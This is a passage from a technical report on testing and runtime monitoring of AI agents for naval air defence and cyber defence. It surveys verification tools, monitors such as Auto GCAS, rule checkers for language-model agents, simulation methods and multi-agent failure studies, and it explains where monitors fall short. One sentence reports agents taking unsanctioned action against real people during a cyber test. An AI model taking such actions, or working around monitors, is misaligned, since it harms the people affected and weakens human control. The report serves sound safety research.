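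Each network has 300 internal units, and each unit either passes its input on or outputs zero. Checking every on-off pattern would involve 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. In 2017, Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a program that avoids checking most of these cases separately. They used it to prove, for instance, that the networks they checked never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. For another rule, the program found a counterexample.

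Later tools can handle image classifiers with millions of parameters, but they usually answer a much narrower question, such as whether a slight change to one particular picture could alter its label. Such a proof for the identification agent would cover small disturbances to one recorded contact, but not unrecorded contacts. Language-model agents are even harder to verify because they are far larger, they take text as input, and "never recommends firing on an airliner" cannot be translated into limits on five numbers. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues acknowledge notable efforts to prove neural-network controllers safe in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), but consider such systems often too complex and changeable for rigorous guarantees. They recommend putting a monitor around the controller instead.

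### Monitors in aircraft

In aerospace, engineers divide control between two components. The primary controller, which may be a pilot or a neural network, proposes a command. A simpler component, which engineers can verify, passes safe commands through and replaces unsafe ones. In the Simplex architecture, the simpler component switches to a trusted backup controller. A filter instead makes the smallest change to the command that keeps the system within its limits.

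The monitor has to act before anything breaks a rule. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit anything but can no longer stop. For a craft that can brake at rate a and has a distance d left before it gets too close, the highest safe closing speed is

v = √(2 × a × d)

With braking of 0.08 metres per second squared and 4 metres left, the speed limit is 0.8 metres per second. The monitor uses only the distance, speed and braking rate. It does not depend on how the primary controller chose its command, so engineers do not have to verify the monitor again when the primary controller changes. This is a considerable advantage when developers retrain agents every few weeks.

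The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) does this for fighter aircraft. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. As the instructor shouted over the radio for the third time, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues recount the case from the released video.

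Before the F-16 fleet received the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, testers flew it for 141 hours and made about 1,600 automatic recoveries, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Even if every recovery succeeded, those flights alone could rule out only failure rates above about 0.2 per cent. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Both organisations developed the system, and neither page reports how often it failed or intervened unnecessarily.

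Auto GCAS also depends on a model of the world. It takes the aircraft's position from GPS and the shape of the ground from a digital terrain database, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*. If the position is wrong, or an obstacle is missing from the database, the aircraft can crash even when the calculation is correct. Hobbs and colleagues say that the guarantee from any such monitor no longer holds when reality departs significantly from the model.

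### Monitors for several spacecraft

When several monitors run at once, their rules can conflict. In *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, van Wijk and Hobbs (2023) simulated five small spacecraft inspecting a sixth. The monitors had to prevent collisions, even if one craft lost power and drifted for 500 seconds. They also enforced limits on speed and distance, and kept each craft out of any position from which it would face the Sun if it turned its sensor towards a neighbour.

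The study compared two arrangements from the same 2,000 starting positions. With a single central filter that had every craft's position and command, all 2,000 runs stayed within the rules. With a separate filter on each craft, which received the other craft's positions but not their commands, 90.95 per cent did, so 181 runs failed. The Sun rule caused every failure. The design of each filter assumed that the craft involved could accelerate away from the forbidden zone at full thrust, but a craft with two conflicting rules to obey could not always do so, and its neighbours' filters did not receive that information. Without the Sun rule, the separate filters also succeeded in all 2,000 runs.

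The task group could have the same problem. Suppose ship A's monitor blocks a shot at the missile because a friendly helicopter is in the way, while ship B's monitor blocks its own ship's shot because it predicts that ship A will fire. Both monitors follow their rules, but neither ship fires.

The central filter had no failures in 2,000 runs, which rules out failure rates above about 0.15 per cent, but only for starting positions like those Dunlap and colleagues sampled. They discarded positions that already broke a rule. In these runs the filters received no commands from a primary controller, so they mostly countered natural drift. Both arrangements also prevented violations when tested against a controller designed to break the rules, but the researchers report only one such simulation for each.

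The researchers left one limit, on fuel use, out of the filter because keeping a craft within the other rules takes fuel. A filter that also had to stop the craft burning fuel might be unable to enforce those rules. Instead, they used a switch that sends a craft about to exceed its fuel limit into a thrust-free orbit around the spacecraft it was inspecting. The craft will not hit that spacecraft while in this orbit, but it may break the other rules.

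Later work has moved beyond simulation. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) ran neural-network controllers and a monitor on drones that imitated spacecraft motion. GURU, the space-surveillance system, applies the Simplex pattern to a hierarchy of agents, with a rules engine as the monitor and conventional physics software as the trusted component. Grosvenor and colleagues argue that a learned model's confidence in its answer cannot replace the monitor, because that confidence shares the model's blind spots.

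### Rule checkers for language-model agents

Several research groups have adapted the idea to language-model agents since 2025. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) reviews the main systems. AgentSpec lets developers write rules that block or correct an agent's action. Pro2Guard learns from earlier runs how likely each situation is to lead to a violation, and intervenes before one occurs. Agent-C enforces the order of actions, such as checking a user's identity before opening a record, while the model is still generating its output. VeriGuard proves properties of a policy in advance, then monitors the agent in use.

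For the task group, such a rule might reject any recommendation that includes an interceptor that has already been launched. To apply it, the software needs the launcher's number in a fixed field, because a checker that had to interpret "send the other one from ship B" could misread it, just as the agents could. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes that the system's owner cryptographically sign each version of the rules and that the checker issue a signed record of every decision. Investigators could then determine which rules were in force during a raid.

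Bhardwaj's own proposal is a contract that tolerates some randomness. It divides rules into hard ones, which the agent must never break, and soft ones, which it may break briefly if it recovers. An agent satisfies the contract if two things are each true with probability at least p:

- every hard rule holds for the whole session
- whenever the share of soft rules it meets falls below 1 − δ, it returns to that level within k steps

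The task group's contract might make the ban on launched interceptors a hard rule and the requirement to list the evidence for each recommendation a soft one. With p = 0.99, the agents could still break a hard rule in one session in a hundred.

In 1,980 sessions with seven models, agents under contract complied with hard rules 88 to 100 per cent of the time, and recovery rates for soft rules ranged from 17 to 100 per cent. The checks added less than 10 milliseconds per action, which is negligible when the officer has 40 seconds. A gate that blocked every breach would produce 100 per cent compliance with hard rules, so the lower figures suggest that the software recorded some breaches without preventing them. Bhardwaj also reports that the contracts detected five to seven soft violations per session that agents without contracts missed. This is weak evidence of better behaviour, because agents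 without contracts had nothing checking those rules.

Contracts can also cover more than single actions. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) grades an agent's whole trajectory and accepts any outcome in a defined class, including a decision to refer the matter to a person. Accepting a range of outcomes suits decision support, where several recommendations may be equally good.

Bhardwaj's first paper combined contracts for several agents by assuming that, after a compliant handover, the second agent's success does not depend on what happened inside the first. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested that assumption over 18,000 missions in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents were copies of the same 24-billion-parameter model, both failed on 90 per cent of the missions on which either failed. Using a different model for the second agent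 reduced this dependence significantly, but choosing that model from another company did not reduce it further.

The effect of this overlap depends on the agents' roles. Suppose each agent fails 10 per cent of the time. If one checks the other, and an error gets through only when both fail, errors would get through 1 per cent of the time if failures were independent, but about 9.5 per cent of the time with the measured overlap. If both agents must succeed, the overlap raises the success rate from 81 per cent to about 89 per cent. The overlap is therefore dangerous when a second copy of a model is counted as a check on the first.

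Bhardwaj and colleagues also calculate a guaranteed success rate without assuming anything about independence. Four agents have 16 combinations of success and failure, and the method finds the worst probabilities for these that still fit how often the agents succeeded separately and together in testing. On one four-agent data set, the guaranteed success rate was 25 per cent, and measuring more joint outcomes raised it to 41 per cent. Both figures are far too low to justify relying on that team. Bhardwaj and colleagues also prove that fitting a standard statistical model of the overlap can be worse than having no guarantee, because more data narrows the estimate around a wrong value.

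### Bad advice that passes the checks

Proofs and monitors enforce only the rules people have written, and only in the world as they have modelled it. If the fusion agent has opened two tracks for one missile, two interceptors can fly at it without breaking the acknowledgement rule. A monitor could treat any two tracks within 200 metres of each other as a single threat, but it would then block the second shot when two missiles really were that close together. The agents could also make the serious mistake of recommending the last interceptor for a slow drone, leaving none for the missile behind it, without breaking any of the rules described so far.

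Aircraft monitors such as Auto GCAS also have a safe action to fall back on, because pulling up is almost always better than hitting the ground. The task group has no equivalent, since neither firing nor holding fire is safe by default. If a monitor withholds a recommendation, the watch officer must still decide how to respond to the missile and has less time to do so.

Runtime monitors are most useful when the recommendations they block could not have worked anyway. If a monitor rejects a recommendation to fire an interceptor that has already been launched, the officer loses no usable option. A rule against using ship positions more than five seconds old would stop the agents from choosing an escort based on where it was a minute ago. These rules do not improve the agents' judgement, but each prevents a specific error that could lose a ship, provided the interceptor count and time stamps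 are correct.

Auto GCAS does not protect against engine failures or enemy fire, but it shows that a narrow guarantee can be very valuable. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to crashes of controllable aircraft into the ground, and the Air Force Research Laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these crashes. For agents in command and control, Richard and colleagues similarly find that documented test methods cannot support broad claims about a whole system, but that narrower claims, including limits enforced at run time, are achievable if the methods mature.

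Auto GCAS's designers already knew from accident records which hazard killed the most pilots. A navy with newly built agents has no such records, so it would have to choose its first rules by judgement and revise them using the monitor's log of blocked recommendations.

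## Tests in simulation

A navy without accident records can still produce failures in a simulator, a program that imitates the sensors, radio links and enemy while the real agents make the decisions. Most published evidence for these systems comes from simulators because the alternatives are impractical. Nobody can fire live missiles at a task group often enough to learn much. Nor can anyone use live intrusions on a working network to train network-defence agents, which decide which computers to isolate or restore during an attack. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, write that evidence for such agents therefore comes almost entirely from simulators and small test networks. More realistic tests can also do harm. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes agents that took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a cyber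 test.

### Planning a test campaign

A test campaign begins with the scenario space, which lists the conditions that can vary and their ranges. For the task group, the conditions include the number, spacing and direction of the missiles, the neutral traffic, the interceptors left and the state of each radio link. Testers then decide how often each condition should appear. A sample full of hard raids finds faults faster, but estimating the failure rate requires the mix of raids that the navy expects at sea.

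The sampling plan sets how many runs each part of the space will get. In an early round of the CAGE Challenges, a public series in which entrants defend a simulated computer network, the organisers tested each entry against three scripted attackers at three episode lengths. They ran 1,000 episodes for each combination of attacker and length, or 9,000 per entry, according to *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024). One attacker did nothing, so a third of the episodes tested only whether the defender would leave the network alone when it was not under attack.

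Testers must also choose between running more scenarios and repeating the same ones. Suppose the loss in a raid has a standard deviation of 3 between scenarios and 4 between runs of the same scenario. If testers run 1,000 scenarios once each, the standard error of the average loss is 0.16. If they run 100 scenarios ten times each, it is 0.33, although both plans use the same amount of computing. The efficient plan is to run most scenarios once and repeat only enough of them to measure the run-to-run variance.

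Scores in simulation can vary widely by chance. The evaluation script for CAGE Challenge 4, the first CAGE challenge in which a team of agents defends an office network, fixes the random numbers for the network but not for the defenders' choices. For KEEP, one of the two standard reference defenders, Rice and colleagues attribute 88.9 per cent of the variation in episode scores to those choices. When they evaluated the same policy twice on the same 100 network settings, the average scores differed by up to 14.9 points. The top two entries on the challenge's leaderboard are only 4.65 points apart, so their order could easily be due to chance.

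Tests should measure how well the mission succeeds and compare the results with baselines. QinetiQ, a British defence contractor, evaluated network-defence agents for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) by how far the network's users achieved their military objectives. Its baselines were the network with no attack and no defender, and the network under attack. Against these, QinetiQ measured how well the defender restored the attacked network and whether it did any harm when there was no attack. Testing for such harm is easy to forget. For the task group, it means running watches with no attack and counting how often the agents recommend firing at harmless vessels, such as fishing boats.

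Testers comparing two versions of the agents should test both on the same raids and analyse the difference raid by raid, which removes much of the variation between scenarios from the comparison. They should also break the results down by condition.

### Making rare failures common

In biased sampling, which statisticians call importance sampling, testers make a rare condition common in the simulator and then adjust the results for its true frequency. Suppose the link to ship C fails in one raid in 1,000, and the agents make a serious error in 20 per cent of those raids and in no others. The true error rate is then 0.0002, or one raid in 5,000. Without biased sampling, testers who simulated 10,000 raids would expect two errors and have about a 14 per cent chance of seeing none.

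Instead, they make the link fail in half of the simulated raids. Each raid with a failed link then gets a weight equal to its real probability divided by its simulated one, 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002. In 1,000 raids, the link fails about 500 times and the agents make about 100 errors, so the estimated rate is

100 × 0.002 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0002

The typical error of this estimate is about 9.5 per cent of its value. Ordinary sampling would need about 555,000 raids to match it.

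The correction relies on knowing how often the link fails in real raids. If an enemy jams it in one raid in ten, the error rate is 2 per cent, a hundred times the estimate, and the simulated results would not reveal the mistake. The method also works badly if testers guess wrongly about where errors occur. A raid with a working link has a weight of about 2, so a single error in such a raid would add 0.2 percentage points to the estimate and make it 11 times as large.

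### Searching for the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing needs no guess about which condition causes trouble. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, treat the search as a game against the system under test. At each step of a simulation, a search program chooses a disturbance, such as a turn by another aircraft, from a model that gives every disturbance a probability. The program's score for a run has three parts:

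- a bonus if the run ends in failure
- a penalty for a run without a failure, equal to the distance by which the aircraft missed each other
- the logarithm of each disturbance's probability, added up over the run

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is the same as multiplying the probabilities, so among the runs that fail, the most likely one gets the highest score. Three disturbances with a probability of 0.1 each have a combined probability of 0.001, so they score higher than a single disturbance with a probability of 0.0001. The program tries many sequences and concentrates on the promising ones. It only has to control the simulator's random numbers, so testers can use it on software whose inner workings they cannot see.

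Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, which tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They counted a failure whenever two aircraft passed within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They ran searches from 100 starting positions with two aircraft and found 18 failures. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot takes to respond, so the one told to climb was by then below the other.

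With three aircraft, 25 of 100 searches found a failure, and some of these failures exposed a flaw in coordination. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, using messages that settle which one climbs and which one descends. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others stays level while they pass above or below it. In these failures, all three aircraft received conflicting messages, so none of them moved out of the way. The developers already knew of the problem and were working on it. This is clearly emergent behaviour, because each aircraft followed its rules and the rules worked for any two of them. A claims protocol that works for ships A and B could fail in the same way when a third armed ship joins.

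The 18 and 25 per cent are not failure rates, because the researchers chose starting positions that were likely to lead to a near-collision and the program then steered each encounter towards one. A search that finds no failures is also inconclusive, because the program may have missed one. To estimate failure rates, the developers sampled encounters directly. In a set of about 75 million, ACAS X had 3.6 near-collisions per 10,000 encounters, compared with 4.4 for TCAS, the system it replaces. Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters in which only one of the two systems fails. They ran each search from 2,700 starting positions and found 28 failures unique to ACAS X and 39 unique to TCAS, which is consistent with the direct sampling in suggesting that ACAS X is safer.

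The method would be slower with language-model agents. If a search took 2,000 simulated raids of 100 seconds each, searching from one starting position would take 2.3 days on one simulator. The search also has to replay a promising raid exactly, which is impossible if the model gives different answers to the same input and testers cannot control the randomness in its answers.

### Learned teams and unfamiliar opponents

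Testers who reuse the opponents from training may miss some of a learned agent's behaviour. Sharma, Zaroukian and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Behaviors in Multi-Agent Target Acquisition*, trained three pursuers and one evader together in an empty square arena. They then froze the evader's policy and replaced the pursuers with ones that followed simple written rules, heading either for the evader's current position or for the point where they could intercept it. The evader began to move in much tighter circles, which it had not done in tests against the pursuers it had trained with. The rule-based teams also hit it far less often, between 144 and 1,377 times in 1,000 episodes, compared with 99,700 times for the original pursuers, partly because the rule-based pursuers did not coordinate.

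Sharma and colleagues call this emergent behaviour, using the term loosely for a habit in a single agent's policy that appeared only when its opponents changed, rather than for a property of the whole team. The habit happened to help the evader, but an allocation agent could just as well have a harmful one.

In 2026, Rice and colleagues tested a learned team against a new opponent, a harsher version of CAGE 4's scripted attacker that they wrote by hand. It has the same set of actions as the original but takes control of computers faster, returns more often to those it already holds and spends more of its time doing damage. KEEP's average loss rose from 187 points an episode to 1,116, and that of the other reference defender, H-MARL Expert, rose from 136 to 843. Some of the increase would occur even if a defender responded perfectly, because the new attacker is more destructive. But the results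 show that a defender's score against one attacker is a poor guide to its losses against another.

The same researchers found that the result of training also varies. They repaired faults in KEEP's training program and trained KEEP three times with different random numbers. One of the resulting policies matched the published one, and another lost 125 more points per episode. Retraining the task group's agents could therefore make them worse, even if the developers follow the same procedure.

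Neither study tested how well a trained team performs with an unfamiliar teammate or a lost radio link. A navy would have unfamiliar teammates as soon as one ship received a software update before the others. Both conditions are easy to test in a simulator. If each of three ships can run either the old or the new version, there are eight combinations, and testers can run all of them on the same raids with each link working and broken.

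### From simulated networks to real software

Cyber defence has the most developed test beds because engineers can build an emulated network, in which virtual machines run the same software as real computers. A simulator represents each machine with only a few variables. *Autonomous Cyber Operations Gym for Training and Evaluating AI Models for Defence* (2026) describes emulation as more expensive and harder to set up than simulation, but preferable for high-stakes experiments because it is closer to deployment.

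Dstl's programme tested agents in two environments. It funded more than £20 million of research over four years, according to Frazer-Nash Consultancy (2025), which led the supply of agents. QinetiQ compared the agents in a simulator called PrimAITE and moved the best one to a more realistic environment, PalisAIDE. QinetiQ says that this revealed gaps between the two environments and that more varied training could make the agents more robust. Its account gives no figures, so outsiders cannot judge how large the gaps were.

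The best public figures come from Sweden. Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, trained single defenders in simulation and then tested them on an emulated network of 37 machines at the Swedish Defence Research Agency. Over 134 two-hour episodes, an automated attacker tried to take over machines, and the defenders could isolate a machine or shut it down. The researchers charged each defender for compromised machines and for the service it interrupted. They also gave the job to five people with experience of reading security logs. With simulated staff at work on the network, the average costs were:

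| Defender | Cost against a focused attacker | Cost against an exploring attacker |
|---|---|---|
| No response at all | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Fixed rule that acts on every alert | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Learned, trained without false alerts | 13,205 | 14,270 |
| Learned, trained with false alerts | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| People | 2,956 | 2,875 |

Every automated defender did worse against the focused attacker than no defender. Ordinary office work set off false alerts, and the defenders reacted by shutting down healthy machines. The better of the learned defenders had trained with a false-alert rate of 1 per cent, but the researchers measured 3.3 per cent on the emulated network with staff present. They could have found that mismatch before testing any agent.

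The ranking also depends on how heavily damage is weighted. On these averages, damage from the focused attack would have to count about 3.4 times as much before the better of the two learned defenders matched making no response. The people did well against both attackers, but their figures are rough because only three people faced one attacker and two faced the other.

Simulation got one comparison right. Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues (2026) report in *The MAL Simulator*, the companion paper on the training simulator, that a learned defender beat the fixed rule when alerts were noisy. The better learned defender later did the same on the emulated network. But they do not compare the simulator's predictions with the network's behaviour in any detail, and they say there is little precedent for doing so.

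In *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) measured how much performance attacking agents lose when moved between simulators. A policy that won 99.1 per cent of episodes in its own simulator won 47.4 per cent in another, even after software had translated its inputs and actions. With additional training to make the two simulators' inputs look alike, the figures were 60.5 and 45.2 per cent, so the gap shrank only because the policy did worse in its own simulator. Both environments were simulators, so the result does not measure how much performance a defender would lose on a real network, but it shows how much a policy can depend on details of the program it trained in.

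### Who checks the simulator

Simulators have faults of their own. CAGE 4 discards any order sent to an agent that is still busy with its last one, and gives no error message. If the discarded order was to restore a computer, it still deducts a point. Both reference defenders check whether an agent is busy before sending an order. When Rice and colleagues switched off that check for H-MARL Expert, its average loss more than doubled, rising by 146 points an episode, although every action on the simulated network stayed the same. In an earlier challenge, according to *CybORG++* (2024), some of the defender's actions did not work as intended and some attacks did not show up in its observations, which probably shaped the strategies that entrants' agents learned.

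Engineers have to remove bugs from the simulator and also show that its world resembles the real one. For ACAS X, researchers built the model of how aircraft meet from many radar recordings of American airspace. A navy can do something similar for its own radars and data links. It can also use the simulator to predict the result of an exercise beforehand. Suppose the simulator predicts that the agents will mislabel 10 per cent of contacts, and at sea they mislabel 12 of 50. If the prediction were right and the contacts independent, a result that bad would occur about three times in 1,000, so the simulator is probably wrong. Seven errors would fit the prediction but support it only weakly, since a true rate of 20 per cent would produce seven or fewer about one time in five.

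Such checks are rare in cyber defence. *Training Automated Defense Strategies Using Graph-based Cyber Attack Simulations* (2023) identified the size of the gap between simulation and reality as a key question for future work. Three years later, Saika and colleagues report that the field still has no agreed quantitative measure of a simulator's fidelity.

The simulated enemy is the hardest part to validate. A scripted attacker doesn't change its plan when the defence succeeds, and defenders trained against it learn the script. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) describes how the winner of the first CAGE Challenge trained one policy for each of the two active attackers and a third to choose between those policies. This approach worked well for the challenge but is poor preparation for a third kind of attack.

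Developers can replace the scripted attacker with one that learns. When Nyberg and colleagues set a trained attacker against their trained defenders in the MAL Simulator, the defenders' performance dropped significantly. Developers can then train new defenders against that attacker, new attackers against those defenders, and so on. Frazer-Nash Consultancy (2024) reports that BAE Systems did this for the UK programme and found its mixture of defenders harder to exploit.

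A learned attacker can still use only the moves that the simulator's programmers included. If they left out decoys, training can't produce a missile that hides among them. A real enemy may therefore do more damage than the trained attacker does. The attacker may also learn to exploit a bug in the simulator and do damage that could not happen in reality, so engineers need to replay its best attacks on an emulated network or real equipment.

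### When simulation is enough

Simulation lets testers repeat a raid exactly or change only one link. It suits comparisons between two versions of the same agents and is a cheap way to find faults. Even a fault found in a crude simulator can be valuable, because engineers can try to reproduce it on real equipment. The National Academies also recommend synthetic data and digital twins, which are detailed software copies of real systems, when real data are scarce or hard to collect.

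A run without failures is much weaker evidence, because the simulator may have left out conditions that would make the agents fail. The National Academies consider it certain that AI models in service will meet conditions absent from their training data, and a simulator built by the same people from the same assumptions is likely to lack those conditions too. Eddy and colleagues' orbital games showed how much a change in sensor error or scoring can alter a result even within one simulator. A claim that officers can rely on the agents in a real raid therefore also needs evidence from trials outside simulation.

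ACAS X had that support from two major rounds of flight tests, in which pilots flew scripted encounters, and a later nine-month evaluation in flights across the United States, according to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025). The scripted encounters covered only a few geometries because the pilots had to stay a safe distance apart, but the tests exposed problems that developers could then correct in the design and the test methods. A navy can check its radars, data links and watch officers at sea in the same way, but not its model of the enemy, because the attackers in an exercise are colleagues following safety rules.

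## Experiments on teams of language-model agents

Most agents in those simulators were small policies trained for a single job. Language models have already learned from a vast range of text, so teams of them can be given almost any task that can be described in writing. Researchers usually pick tasks that are cheap to run and easy to mark, such as answering customers, fixing code or analysing company accounts. A smaller group of experiments asks language models to make military decisions.

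### How agent teams fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 failure modes in three categories, and many later studies use this list. The researchers ran seven popular frameworks, which are software packages for connecting agents, and collected traces, the logs of what each team wrote and did. Human experts defined the failure modes from 150 traces and reached an agreement score of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The researchers then applied the list to 1,642 traces with the help of a language-model grader.

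| Category | Share of recorded failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2 per cent | An agent ignores its instructions, repeats a step or loses the conversation history |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3 per cent | An agent withholds information, ignores another agent's input or fails to ask for clarification |
| Task verification | 23.5 per cent | An agent stops too early or approves a wrong result |

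Each of these failures could occur aboard ship A. For example, the identification agent might have data showing that a contact's transponder has been cutting out and not pass it to the threat-ranking agent. The shares describe how recorded failures divide up, so they don't give a failure rate, and they are a poor guide to how dangerous each kind of failure is. Withheld information makes up less than 1 per cent of the failures, but it would be the worst of them if the missing fact were that the contact is an airliner.

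The traces come from models of the GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 generation, and newer models may fail in different proportions. The list also reflects the teams Cemri and colleagues studied, whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that work for different owners and keep some information private. Three of the 14 modes, including lost conversation history, do not arise in such teams, and some new modes appear. A task group that included an allied navy's ship, with its own agents and private information, would be closer to this second kind of team.

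### The same test, twice

Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026), in *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, compared two ways of passing on warnings about failed attempts. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, two attempts at each of 100 customer-service tasks from a retail benchmark. When an attempt failed, the software stored its last three actions. In one design, the agent received a summary of the stored failures before the second attempt. In another, the software attached a warning whenever the agent repeated a stored action. A third design passed on nothing.

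The first attempt produced the more important result. The store was still empty, so all three designs gave the model the same instructions and tools, yet they succeeded on 62, 44 and 54 per cent of the tasks. The 18-point gap between the first two was statistically significant on a standard test. When the researchers repeated the experiment, the second design led the first by 3 points.

Those averages don't show how often individual results changed. Between the two designs with the most closely matched set-ups, 32 of the 100 tasks ended differently in the first experiment and 26 in the second. With 32 changed results, chance can easily produce a gap of up to about 11 points between the two designs' averages. The researchers had set the model to its least random setting, but its supplier offers no way to make it repeat an answer exactly. The customer was also a language model, so once it phrased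 something differently, the rest of the conversation could go differently too. A navy could remove the variation from this second source by replaying a recorded raid, but the agents' messages to one another would still differ. If the task group's agents were equally variable, a single successful demonstration would be weak evidence of what they would recommend in the same raid the next day.

The warnings themselves made no detectable difference. On the second attempt, all three designs succeeded on 54 per cent of tasks. Among tasks where the first attempt had failed, agents that received warnings recovered slightly less often, but there were so few of these tasks that the difference could be due to chance.

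Kaliyev and Maryanskyy then compared ten published gains from coordination with their own measure of noise. Seven were below 12 points, the upper end of the 95 per cent interval for the gap between the matched designs, and an eighth was between 12 and 15. Their summary, that seven of ten recent coordination designs report effects below the noise, slightly overstates the comparison, because the ten results come from eight papers and one of the seven is for Reflexion, a method that improves a single agent. They also did not rerun any of the designs. The noise depends on the model, the number of tasks and the kind of task, and on airline tasks from the same benchmark, the gaps between their own designs were close to zero. They say the comparison is not a verdict on the ten results, but it is a good reason to distrust a small gain that nobody has repeated.

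Their sample-size calculation is more useful to a tester. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement in success rate from 50 to 60 per cent, a tester needs about 249 tasks if both designs attempt the same ones, or 388 for each design if they don't. Detecting a 5-point improvement requires about 1,000 shared tasks.

*When Agents Coordinate* (2026) tested teams of two, four and eight coding agents and ran every configuration ten times, which is more than usual. At a success rate of 50 per cent, ten runs leave an uncertainty of about 31 percentage points either way. Under a rule the researchers had set in advance, 93 of the 172 configurations needed more runs, 25 because the success rate was too imprecise and the rest because some measure of how the agents communicated was. The researchers decided against the extra runs because their main conclusions pool many configurations.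 That is reasonable for a study of general patterns, but a navy buying one configuration would need the extra runs.

### Models and the software around them

A team's behaviour also depends on the framework that carries its messages, gives it access to tools and handles errors. *MASEval* (Emde, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026) implemented the same team designs in three frameworks and ran each with three models of similar price: GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The tasks covered business requests, research, bargaining and resistance to attacks by another agent. The gap between the best and worst scores averaged 14.2 percentage points when only the model changed and 12.4 when only the framework changed.

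Some of that spread is noise. If each score had a standard error of 5 points, three equally good frameworks would still show a gap of about 8 points, on average, between the best and worst scores. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that such tests are noisy and ask readers to look at the overall pattern. The models were also deliberately chosen to be similar in price, and comparing a cheap model with an expensive one would probably make the choice of model look more important.

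The largest gaps are harder to attribute to chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 90 per cent on travel requests in one framework and 60 per cent in another. In the security tests, Gemini 3.0 Flash resisted 60 per cent of attacks on its travel planning in one framework and 94 per cent in another.

A framework and a model can fail in combination, as smolagents and GPT-5-mini did in one benchmark. Smolagents requires a tool call at every step, and GPT-5-mini tends to send the user clarifying questions. When GPT-5-mini reached the benchmark's limit of five questions, it misread the error message and sent the question again, rephrased, up to 23 times. It often completed the task eventually, but used at least ten times as much text as the other models. No other pairing of model and framework did this, so separate tests of GPT-5-mini and smolagents could both have missed it. Safety tests of individual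 models have the same weakness, since models that were safe alone have produced unsafe results in combination.

### How errors spread through a team

Whether a team beats a single agent depends heavily on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared one agent with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Teams and single agents had the same tools and the same total token budget. The changes in this table are relative to the single agent's success rate. For example, the best team on the finance task raised the success rate from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent, a relative gain of about 81 per cent.

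| Task | Single agent's success | Change with a team, from worst design to best |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 per cent | +57 to +81 per cent |
| Web research | 31.8 per cent | −35 to +9 per cent |
| Office work | 62.9 per cent | −11 to +6 per cent |
| Command-line computer tasks | 34.4 per cent | −19 to +2 per cent |
| Software repair | 52.2 per cent | −15 to −2 per cent |
| Planning in a crafting game | 56.8 per cent | −70 to −39 per cent |

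In the finance tasks, one agent could read regulatory news while others studied company filings and operations, and an orchestrator combined their findings. In the crafting game, each step depends on the one before. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the object in three turns. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although looking up the recipe took one step and every agent could already see the inventory. Across all tasks and designs, the average change from adding agents was −0.3 per cent.

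The best-supported finding is that teams gain little once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 per cent of tasks. As models improve, single agents pass that threshold on more tasks, so the case for a team weakens unless it does something that one agent cannot. However, the fixed text budget puts teams at a disadvantage because each member gets only a share of it. A navy that cared more about accuracy than computing costs could give every agent as much text as it needed, and might see larger gains from teams.

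The four designs differ in which agents communicate with each other. Independent agents work alone, and the software joins their answers without comparing them. Decentralised agents debate with one another. Centralised agents report to an orchestrator. Hybrid teams also have an orchestrator, but their agents exchange some messages directly.

| Design | Success | Turns per task | Error factor in the traces |
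|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6 per cent | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0 per cent | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7 per cent | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3 per cent | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2 per cent | 44.3 | 5.1 |

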